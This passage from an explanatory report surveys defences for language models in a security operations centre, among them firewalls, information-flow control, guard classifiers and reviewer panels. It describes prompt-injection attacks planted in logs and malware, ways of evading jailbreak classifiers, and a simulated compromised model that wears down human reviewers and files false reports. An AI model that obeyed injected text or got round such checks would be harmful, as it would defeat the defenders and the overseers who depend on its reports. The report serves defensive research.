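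The trial run showed that the rule would have hidden 31 alerts over the past 30 nights, one for each report and one more from 02:14 last night, when the attacker's request got through. A fixed check could stop this rule by refusing any rule that would have hidden an alert belonging to an open case. But if the analyst has already read the model's summary and closed the case as low severity, the rule passes because the extra alert no longer belongs to an open case.

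If the model had proposed the rule a day earlier, the trial run would have found 30 alerts, all false. The rule would have passed every check, and the model's reasoning would have been sound, but the rule would still have hidden the theft the following night. A trial run on past logs can identify the alerts a rule would have hidden, but it cannot test the rule against an attack that has not happened yet.

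A better rule would also name the machine that opened the database connection. The reports come from a reporting server and the attacker's requests come through the website, so the alert would still fire for the attacker. A schema can require this condition once somebody thinks of it, but careful coding of the filter can't supply it otherwise. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core comes with computer-checked proofs, which is close to what Anderson wanted, but the monitor still "cannot enforce the missing rule" if the policy lacks a requirement.

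### The Language Converter Firewall

A model's prose is much harder to check with fixed rules than its tool calls, because prose has no schema. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) address this by converting the prose into a format that has a schema.

The Language Converter Firewall is designed for a personal assistant that negotiates with companies' agents, for example to book a holiday. A travel company's agent may try to persuade the assistant to book a more expensive hotel or reveal the user's medical history. The firewall allows only messages that fit a small artificial language, defined as L = (K, V, T), so it doesn't have to recognise every possible wording of a manipulation attempt.

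K is a finite set of permitted keys, such as the price per night or the star rating. For each key, V gives either a complete list of permitted values or a type. The room type, for instance, must be standard, deluxe or suite. T contains the constraints on typed values, such as a decimal number for a price or a date for an arrival. The language can also combine types into a fixed format, such as one date, the word "to" and another date. It has no key for a general message or request, so it cannot express an appeal to hurry before the offer ends.

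A message goes through three stages:

- A language model reads the message and rewrites it as keys and values. The researchers use a model here because agents can express dates and prices in too many ways for ordinary code to recognise.
- A program checks each key and value against L and removes whatever does not fit. No model takes part in this stage.
- The program replaces any remaining free text, such as the name of a hotel, with a label like "hotel_3". The assistant works with the label, and the program restores the real name when the assistant replies.

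The design's security depends on the second and third stages. An attacker might manipulate the converting model, but its output still has to fit L. This guarantees only the output's form. If the converting model misreads a price of €145 as €154, the program passes it because €154 is also a valid price.

Writing L by hand would be tedious, so another model derived it from records of honest conversations. The researchers left attacks out of these records because attacks could have introduced keys that no honest booking needs. The resulting languages had between 112 and 217 keys.

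The researchers tested the converter together with a second firewall, which makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant sees it. For example, it replaces a home address with "the Paris area". They ran 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance tasks. These included privacy attacks, meant to extract information, and security attacks, meant to change the assistant's choices or actions. The table shows the results for an assistant running on GPT-5, one of four models they tried.

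| Attack success rate with GPT-5 | No firewall | Converter alone | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy attacks, all three kinds of task | 84% | not reported | 10% |
| Security attacks, all three kinds of task | 60% | not reported | 3% |
| Privacy attacks, travel only | 89% | 21% | 8% |
| Security attacks, travel only | 55% | 1% | 3% |

The difference between 1% and 3% in the last row is within the margin of error, so the converter accounts for nearly all the protection against security attacks on the travel tasks. The firewalls did little harm to the assistant's work. With GPT-5, the share of required steps covered by its travel plans rose slightly under security attacks, from 95% to 97%, and fell slightly under privacy attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, coverage fell by three or four points. GPT-5 also graded all the results, but it compared them with prepared answers, which left little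 room for subjective judgment.

About three-quarters of the remaining security failures, most of them in insurance, involved an outside agent offering a genuine product that the user did not need. Such an offer fitted L. Abdelnabi and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can fill valid fields with false data, such as an invented rating, and that the firewall may make this worse. The firewall leaves the false data in place but removes the pushy sales pitch that might have made the assistant suspicious.

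None of the tests involved security work. The converter protected a trusted assistant from outside messages, whereas a SOC would use it to protect its tools from the model. The idea carries over fairly well to suppression rules, which have few fields and mostly take values from known lists. It would work badly for incident summaries, because file names, commands and pieces of code are free text, and replacing them with placeholders such as "file_3" and "address_7" would remove the evidence an analyst needs. The researchers expect their guarantees to weaken in any field where more of the content is free text.

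### Tracking where data came from

The checks so far look at what an output contains. Information-flow control also tracks where the contents came from and restricts the model's actions accordingly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Microsoft called FIDES.

In FIDES, every piece of data carries an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label, so combining public and secret data produces secret data. A confidentiality label can also be a list of readers, and the result then keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read the incident notes, and Ben and Carla may read the staff records, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before each consequential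 tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy forbids the call if untrusted data influenced the decision to make it.

This is a problem in a SOC, where attackers write part of the logs. Once the model has read one untrusted line, everything it does afterwards is suspect. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states that a model that reads untrusted data should drop to the privilege of the data's source. Under this principle, a model that reads an intruder's data should have no privileges.

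CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, avoids the problem by dividing the work between two models. It builds on the "Dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed two years earlier. Suppose the analyst asks the system to investigate the SQL injection alert and isolate the server if any request got through. A planning model receives the analyst's instruction and the tool descriptions, but not the firewall's log. It writes a short program that fetches the log, uses a second model to check whether any request got through and, if so, isolates the server named in the alert. The second model reads the log but has no tools, and the planning model never receives its answer. An instruction hidden in the log cannot add a step, such as disabling an administrator's account, because the program is written before the log is read.

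CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks these tags at every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Without the tags, hostile text could change the data the program sends even if it didn't change the program itself.

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. It plants hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. According to Aljumaily and colleagues' summary of the original paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

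With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues discounted these after inspecting them. FIDES needed its policies to stop every attack, since 21 succeeded when the researchers switched the policies off.

Enforcing the policies reduced task completion more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary states that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was under the same policies. Averaged over the four kinds of task, an agent with no policies completed about 84% and FIDES about 50%. FIDES did considerably better with a better model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 instead of 41%.

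Many of the failures were by design. Some banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Only 5% of the office tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Investigating an intrusion is almost entirely data-dependent, so a SOC should expect a failure rate closer to the one in banking.

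FIDES can partly address this by limiting the second model's reply to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list, before showing it to the planning model. A yes-or-no reply leaves very little room for a hostile instruction, but it can still be wrong.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the same weakness in CaMeL "branch steering". Untrusted data cannot add a step to the program, but it can determine which existing steps run. If text in the log leads the second model to conclude that the firewall blocked everything, the program leaves the server connected. The paper does not count this as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because the planning model wrote both branches, but the result is as bad for the SOC as the false summary.

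Their main concern is systems in which several agents work together. If one agent passes text from a database to another as part of a request, the second agent treats the text as a trusted instruction. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and fix it by sending instructions and data through separate channels. They adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with the separate channels. Boundary laundering caused all the attacks that succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately. The same risk would arise in a SOC where one agent searches the logs and passes its findings to another that can isolate machines.

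On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the separate channels lowered the rate for those two models by less than one further point.

AgentDojo's attacks have also become too easy to reveal differences between the best systems. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence of general immunity. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model tested resisted all 105 attacks from the Slack tasks even with the policies switched off, so that comparison cannot show how much the policies contribute.

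### Authority outside the model

All these designs use code that the model cannot change to limit what it may do. The alternative is to train or instruct the model to behave better. Aljumaily and colleagues compared the two approaches on small open-weight Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 156 attacks for each combination of model and defence.

With the strictest fixed checks in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's action in 64% of the attacks and the larger one in 84%, but the checks let through only 1.3% and 7.7%, respectively. By comparison, instructing the models to ignore planted commands reduced the share of attacks they went along with from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger one.

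When the researchers marked the untrusted text and added a model to detect attacks, the rates fell to 12% for the smaller model and zero for the larger, so this defence beat the fixed checks for the larger model. The attacks did not adapt to the defences. The researchers argue that a persistent attacker would wear down such a detector, but they tested this only in a simulation that assumed it, and the larger model's results contradicted the assumption.

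The case for outside authority is stronger when the model may be hostile, because a hostile model can ignore an instruction not to cause harm but can't use a password it doesn't have. In the simulation, a fully compromised model carried out a severe action every time when only instructions and detectors were in place, and never under the strictest fixed checks.

Under those checks, the model still caused an unauthorised effect in 23% of the simulated cases, mostly by writing false reports or putting bad links in permitted emails. Aljumaily and colleagues scored the average harm at only 0.69 out of 10, but they rated each action by the tool it used and ignored the content, so writing any file counted as 3. In a SOC, a false report that closes a real case may be the worst thing the model can do, so a score that accounted for content would probably be higher. GitHub acknowledges a similar gap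 in its system, where an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

Outside authority also depends on the data the code consults, such as the inventory of machines. *Agenra* gives the example of a monitor that follows its rules correctly, but a compromised directory returns the wrong address.

Human approval does not replace the fixed checks, at least in the simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues modelled a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful requests from a compromised model that keeps asking. With no other checks, the model got a severe action approved in 93% of cases even when the reviewer never tired, and in every case when the reviewer did. They propose another fixed rule that refuses all further requests once a task has used up its allowance.

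A team could combine these measures for suppression rules by letting the model propose rules but never install them. The team might allow three proposals per case and show the analyst each one with its trial run. The analyst would still have to notice that one of the 31 alerts came from 02:14.

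## Checks made by a second model

A guard model that checks the first model's output could read the 31 alerts from the suppression rule's trial run before the analyst does. It could find that 30 of the database connections came from the reporting server and one from the website, and hold back the rule. Whether it would do so depends on what its builders gave it to read and told it to look for, and most published guard models are built to look for other things.

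### From text to decision

The simplest guard models read a single message, either the request to the protected model or its reply. Others read both together, or the whole conversation. The suppression rule alone gives a guard no reason to object, but a guard that also reads the task, the log and the trial run can see the 02:14 alert.

The guard then applies a policy, which describes what to stop. Some guards receive the policy as text with every message. For example, each call to Llama Guard, Meta's line of guard models, places the messages in a template that lists 14 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. Developers can also train a policy into the guard. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of harmful and permitted content, had a language model generate examples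 of each, and trained its guards on the examples.

Many guards output a score. A classifier may produce a number between 0 and 1 directly. If a guard answers in words, its operator can use the probability that the guard assigned to the word "unsafe" as the score.

The filter blocks any output that scores above a set threshold. If a guard gives the suppression rule a score of 0.3, the rule passes at a threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.2 blocks it along with every harmless rule that scores above 0.2. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, and no setting avoids both unless the guard scores every bad output above every good one.

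A common way to choose the threshold is to decide first how many false blocks are tolerable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set each guard's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. A SOC could do the same with a month of its own model's sound outputs. That threshold might not suit a serious incident, though, because the outputs would then contain far more attack commands than in a quiet month.

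Anthropic calls the extra caution in a threshold a "safety margin". It set a wider margin for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. The company says these classifiers are not meant to block benign uses such as log analysis and SOC work, but accepts that they will block some of this work.

A system can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. When Fable 5's biology safeguards are triggered, for example, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. A SOC could likewise send a doubtful suppression rule to a slower, better guard before involving an analyst.

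### Llama Guard and the tools around it

Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, appears to be the newest Llama Guard model. It has 12 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, it labels content safe or unsafe and lists the categories that unsafe content violates. The category closest to a SOC's concerns is code interpreter abuse, which NVIDIA (2025) says includes denial-of-service attacks, container escapes and attempts to gain higher privileges. No category covers closing a genuine alert or isolating the wrong server.

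In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on conversations about nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, scams and racist content. Llama Guard 4's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful conversations it caught and the share of benign ones it passed, was 93%. It wrongly flagged 3% of the benign conversations, which the researchers had written to resemble the harmful ones. It caught about 81% of the conversations in which users sought help with SQL injection. These figures are approximate at best, because for some categories they conflict with another accuracy measure in the same table.

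LlamaFirewall, which Meta released alongside Llama Guard 4, coordinates several safety tools, according to Trend Hunter's *Meta Introduces a New Llama Security Update for its AI Models*. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta updated at the same time, checks for prompt injection and for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Its smallest version has only 22 million parameters. *Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) classes LlamaFirewall as a protection for tool-using agents against injected instructions and unsafe actions, which is closer to what a SOC needs than a filter for offensive content.

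NeMo Guardrails, the toolkit that Rubrik Zero Labs called a semantic firewall, runs checks that its operator chooses. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24 describe three outcomes for a check: allow, block or transform. The operator can run several "self-checks" in sequence, in which a language model answers a question about the content. Each can have its own prompt and model, and the sequence stops at the first block. A SOC could use one prompt to ask whether a summary omits any request that got through, and another to ask whether a suppression rule names the machine responsible for the false alarms.

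Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to attach the toolkit to an MCP gateway, where a SOC would want it, so that it checks agents' tool calls. NVIDIA has also added a component that runs checks before and after every model call an agent makes.

Some of the recent fixes change what the toolkit does when a check itself fails. If the toolkit can't interpret a guard model's reply, it now reports an error, whereas previously it could treat the content as having passed. If a check on a streamed reply fails, the toolkit stops the reply. A team using an older version should test both cases, because a filter that passes content it failed to check does not meet Anderson's first requirement. The release notes give no detection rates, and a single rate would mean little because the result depends on the models and prompts the operator chooses.

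### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about the performance of its guards than most developers have. The first version, since replaced, used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden questions (Anthropic).

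Further testing showed that attackers could evade the classifiers by scattering a harmful request through innocent material, or by having the model reply in code words that a classifier could not interpret without the request. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the request.

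A later design divides the work into two stages to save computing. The first stage uses little computing and screens everything, while a stronger classifier examines only what the first stage flags. Because a flag no longer means a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the first stage. In the final version, the first stage is a small calculation on the protected model's internal activity.

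Paid testers attacked each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
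| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, first one reading internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and reply together seems to have helped. Testers found a serious attack about once in every 53,000 attempts on the old design and once in 113,000 on the exchange classifier. The final version improved further, but that result is based on a single discovery in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, so the improvement could easily be chance. No tester found an attack that got that version to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

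Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. But their rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of the drop.

None of this measures how well such a classifier would judge a SOC's outputs. The most transferable finding is that a guard should read a reply together with the request that led to it, because a reply like "Isolate the database server" can be sensible for one task and alarming for another.

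### Reading a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Activations reflect what the model is doing with the text, and a guard can use them to find evidence that may be missing from the words alone.

The calculation in Anthropic's final version is a linear probe. At each token, which is a word or part of a word, the probe takes the activations ψ, multiplies each by a learned weight in W, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total to a probability:

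p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger the alarm. They also focused training on the places where the probe's output most strongly indicated harm. Otherwise the probe would have learned to flag the harmless openings of conversations that later turned harmful.

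On about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier attacks, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the harmful ones, nearly matching a separate guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the guard's than two separate guards' scores did with each other, so the probe and guard together caught more than either did alone. In the deployed design, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the guard, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard's.

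A SOC that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can protect itself by reading the model's activations, which customers of a hosted model generally can't do.

GAVEL makes such checks easier to understand and change. Rozenfeld and colleagues divide behaviour into "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, creating content or telling someone to click on a link. For each element they collect a few hundred short texts, ask the protected model to revise them while thinking about that element, and record its activations. A small detector learns to recognise each pattern. Ordinary code then applies rules written in terms of the elements. The rule for phishing, for example, is:

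create content AND (tell someone to click OR ask someone to provide something OR personal information)

An administrator can change a rule without retraining anything, and can find out which elements triggered it. The researchers hope security teams will share these rules, as they already share rules for malware and network attacks.

GAVEL, using 23 elements, nine rules and the small open model Mistral-7B, reached a balanced accuracy of 96% and flagged almost none of the benign conversations written to resemble misuse. It did worse on everyday material, flagging 8.8% of the conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. Wrongly blocking 8.8% of conversations would make the filter unusable for most purposes. GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the nine sets of test conversations, which may have made the patterns easier to recognise.

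The stronger result comes from comparing GAVEL with GPT-4, which the researchers told exactly what to look for. The two did equally well on plain violations. When the team hid the harmful content in harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that reinforced delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model might do better. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described GAVEL as a research project in July, when the team was about to present it at the Black Hat security conference.

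Nobody appears to have written GAVEL rules for a SOC, and the existing ones could raise false alarms there. The rule for SQL injection combines the elements "SQL query crafting" and "incorrect SQL syntax". A model that writes a database query while quoting the malformed commands an attacker typed into the customer portal might well show both.

### Narrow questions for a general model

A team that has no labelled examples can give a general language model written instructions and ask it to act as a judge. Guida and colleagues built their Cognitive Firewall this way, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 as the judge. (Another research group has used the same name for an unrelated system that protects web browsers.) The judge answers four separate questions:

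- Would a full answer give the user something harmful in itself?
- Is the user claiming a role or permission in order to unlock a restricted answer?
- Has the conversation been escalating towards a harmful goal?
- Does the model's reply contain something harmful?

The judge answers the first three questions before the protected model replies and the fourth afterwards. Each answer is a label with a one-sentence reason, so there is no score or threshold. A single bad label blocks the exchange. The researchers chose this rule because averaging can hide one clear sign of escalation among several reassuring scores.

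They protected a Mistral model and compared the design with several published guards. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Test | Conversations | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Granite Guardian | Cognitive Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 100 | 45% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gradual escalation | 50 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
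| Harmful task split into innocent questions | 50 | 30% | 36% | 20% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 50 | 74% | 38% | 26% | 14% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 120 | 0% | 3% | 21% | 8% |

The ordinary guards did well against direct requests but poorly when the harm was spread over several messages. Llama Guard 3 did worse than no defence on the split tasks, which shows how much chance affects results from 50 conversations. The Cognitive Firewall's lead over Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model, on human-written jailbreaks could also be due to chance.

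The second question barely affected these results because almost nobody in the conversations claimed any authority. The researchers therefore wrote 16 attacks that did, and the firewall blocked 12 of them. It blocked none of ten harmless messages that mentioned a role. Most of the missed attacks used invented credentials, which the judge is designed to let through so that it does not refuse genuine professionals.

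The test has weaknesses that Guida and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They tested the judge partly on conversations they had used to develop its instructions, although results on fresh conversations were similar. The larger model that graded the results belongs to the same Qwen family as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes. The researchers did not measure how often the firewall interrupts a long, harmless conversation, or test whether text in a conversation could manipulate the judge. Because one model answers all four questions, a successful manipulation could change every answer.

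In a SOC the person asking is usually a trusted analyst, so the questions about the user would need rewriting. The judge might instead check whether a log entry contains a claim that a manager approved a change, and treat that claim as unverified until another system confirms it. Asking several narrow questions should carry over more easily. For example, a general model can answer "Does this summary account for every request that got through?", and an analyst can check the answer.

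### The Minimizer and the Sanitizer

A guard can also correct what it reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, placed two rewriting models between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer checks what goes to a tool, and the Sanitizer checks what comes back. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task, U, which the system trusts.
2. The agent chooses a tool, T, and writes the arguments for the call, I.
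3. The Minimizer receives the arguments, the task and the tool's description. It removes confidential information that the task does not require, which leaves I′.
4. The tool runs with I′ and returns an output, O.
5. The Sanitizer receives O, the task and I′. It writes a new version of the output without any suspected instructions, O′.
6. The agent reads O′ and never the original. It then makes another call, which goes back to step 2, or finishes the task.

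In the SQL injection case, the SOC's model might query an outside service about the attacker's address and include a customer's name in the request. The Minimizer would remove the name. If the service's reply contained an instruction for the model to close the alert, the Sanitizer would remove the instruction.

The researchers tested both models on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, using GPT-4o as the agent. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

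| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.69% | 83.02% | 50.01% |
| Minimizer | 18.15% | 70.01% | 50.03% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 74.09% | 69.15% |
| Both | 0% | 58.41% | 58.59% |

The Minimizer helped mainly when an attacker was trying to steal data, because it limited the data that tools received and could leak. It also removed details that the tasks needed, so adding it to the Sanitizer reduced utility without improving security. The Sanitizer stopped every attack, and the agent completed more tasks under attack with it than without it.

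The Sanitizer's effect on ordinary work is less clear. The agent's measured utility was nine points lower with the Sanitizer than without a defense, but each figure had a margin of error of more than five points. The researchers found nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer in place. They attributed two of these failures to text the Sanitizer had removed and seven to the agent's mistakes.

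Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticise the benchmarks in much of their paper and do not treat the 0% as proof of security. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted instruction overwrites information that the agent needs, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the instruction. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's tools on the agent. When the researchers let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

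The researchers therefore wrote stronger attacks and tested the defence on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one failed. The benchmark's own attacks, used first, never got past the Sanitizer. Deceptive text disguised as trusted background information then succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the last stage, a language model that knew about the defence revised its attacks over ten rounds and succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a rival defence that detects suspicious passages and removes them, failed in 75.5% of cases. The researchers attribute the difference to the Sanitizer rewriting the whole output. Their breakdown of these attacks has no figures for the Minimizer, so its 18.15% covers only the weaker attacks.

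The Minimizer is closer to a semantic firewall than the Sanitizer is, because it inspects what the model sends. But it only removes unnecessary information, so it would pass a suppression rule that hides a theft if every field in the rule were necessary. In a SOC, the Sanitizer could delete evidence, because attack commands in a log look very much like the instructions it is meant to remove.

### Harmful text and wrong changes

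A more basic problem with using any of these guards in a SOC is that they are trained to detect harmful content, such as weapons recipes, hate speech or malware. The request to isolate the payroll server contains no such content, so it would not trigger them.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes Aethelgard, also called AgentWarden, a control system built mainly to limit which tools an AI agent can use. During testing, a model asked for a way to take remote control of a computer wrote out the instructions as ordinary text without calling any tool, so the controls on tool calls had nothing to inspect. Sidik and Rokach therefore added an output filter that passes the text of each reply to Llama Guard 3.

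In a test on seven saved replies, the filter caught all four dangerous ones, which contained remote-access commands or ways to steal passwords and cloud credentials, and flagged none of the three safe ones. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because a filter that missed half of all dangerous replies would still catch four out of four about one time in sixteen.

In the filter's one reported mistake outside that test, Llama Guard 3 classified an agent's tool calls as violent crime because they were written as marked-up text. Sidik and Rokach fixed this by making the filter skip replies that consist only of tool calls, which is reasonable because the filter was meant for prose. Other parts of Aethelgard still check tool calls, using fixed rules and a small classifier trained on 273 examples. In a test of 500 tasks, that classifier blocked about 22 harmless requests to write files.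 In a SOC, the filter that checks for meaning would therefore examine the incident summary but skip the tool calls that create a suppression rule or request isolation.

The objection is therefore strong against content classifiers but weaker against second models in general, because a team can give a general-purpose model the proposed change and the state of the system, and ask it what the consequences would be. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes doing this with a panel of models that vote.

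### A panel that votes on changes

Under this proposal, an agent must submit a contract instead of changing a system directly. The contract names the target, the operation and the conditions that must still be true afterwards, such as "at least one usable backup exists". It comes with a signed record of what the agent read and did.

Ordinary code then estimates how much damage the change could do. It scores five things from 0 to 1: the share of the system affected (B), the privileges needed (P), how hard the change is to reverse (I), how sensitive the data is (D) and how incomplete the evidence is (U). With three adjustable weights, γ, λ and η, the overall score R is:

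base = max(B × P, γ × I, λ × D)

R = 1 − (1 − base) × (1 − η × U)

Taking the maximum instead of an average prevents low scores from hiding one serious danger. Suppose isolating the database server scores 0.5 for B, 0.8 for P, 0.2 for I and 0.3 for D, and all the weights are 1. The base score is then 0.4. If half the relevant evidence is missing, so that U is 0.5, the overall score rises to 0.7.

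A higher score brings in more reviewers and requires more agreement. In the prototype, two, four or seven reviewers, drawn from a pool of four different models, checked each change. Each reviewer had a role, such as database administrator, security auditor or backup specialist. The reviewers could read the relevant system state, which the control system fetched for them, but could not change anything. Each approval counted in proportion to the reviewer's record and its estimated confidence. Certain roles could veto some changes outright. A separate gate, written in ordinary code, checked the signed votes before carrying out the change.

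He and Yu tested the design on 500 invented changes to cloud systems, databases and access permissions. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous. The unsafe changes were much like the faults in the SQL injection case, in that each was well formed and authorised but wrong in the circumstances. One deletes old backup files from a disk that holds the only usable backup. The researchers used 100 of the changes to adjust the system and ran the rest five times each, leaving the ambiguous ones out of the main results.

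| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel made up of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials. Models can evidently judge whether a change is right, at least when they are given the relevant facts and the conditions to preserve. When He and Yu replaced the reviewers' roles with generic instructions, the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and rejected 15.1% of safe ones. Removing the requirement for variety among the reviewers raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%, and removing the vetoes raised them to 3.7%.

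The comparison favors the mixed-model panel in two ways. First, the 18.5% comes from an agent that reviewed its own work, which is not an acceptable check on an untrusted model. A fairer baseline would be one independent reviewer with the same evidence and a well-chosen role, but the main results do not include one. Second, the single-model panel used only the compact model from the pool, so some of its failures may be due to a weaker model rather than a lack of variety.

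The invented changes were also probably easier to judge than real ones. The researchers generated them from templates and derived the labels from conditions they had defined. A real SOC often doesn't know which conditions matter until something goes wrong, and many of its decisions would fall among the ambiguous cases. None of the changes involved suppressing an alert or isolating an infected machine.

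A panel also loses much of its value if its members make the same mistakes. He and Yu simulated this by increasing the correlation between the reviewers' errors. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% when the errors were independent to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4% when the errors coincided completely. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, since they may have learned from much of the same text. The researchers advise teams to keep measuring the correlation as the models change.

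To check the narrow version of the suppression rule, a team could assign one reviewer the role of detection engineer and give it the 31 alerts and the source of each connection. The reviewer would then be unlikely to miss the 02:14 alert, even if the analyst had already closed the case. If the review had taken place a day earlier, when there was no such alert, the evidence would have supported approving the rule, though a reviewer told to look for ways an intruder could exploit the rule might still have rejected it.

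## When hostile evidence has misled the model

The reviewer with the 31 alerts works from logs. If the attacker who got through at 02:14 put a misleading sentence in the request, the SOC's model, the reviewer and the analyst might all read it.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

A log entry for a web request usually records the address the visitor asked for, what the visitor typed into a form, and a line identifying the visitor's browser. An attacker can put any text in all three, and in the usernames of failed logins. The web application firewall correctly copies this text into its log unchanged, and the SOC's model then reads it.

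Prompt injection usually takes less work in a SOC than elsewhere. To reach an office assistant, an attacker has to plant text in a document or web page and wait for the assistant to open it. In a SOC, the attack itself delivers the text, because security tools record attacks. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that one request can carry both the attempt to break in and the text meant to hide it.

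Cloud systems have the same weakness. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built a system in which a model investigates anyone who touches a decoy storage folder. Nobody has an honest reason to open the folder, so its alerts are reliable. But if attackers can write to it, they can choose file names they expect a defender's model to read.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

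Malware authors have already tried to mislead models that examine their code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished program that someone uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program contained an instruction for any model examining it to report no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the instruction.

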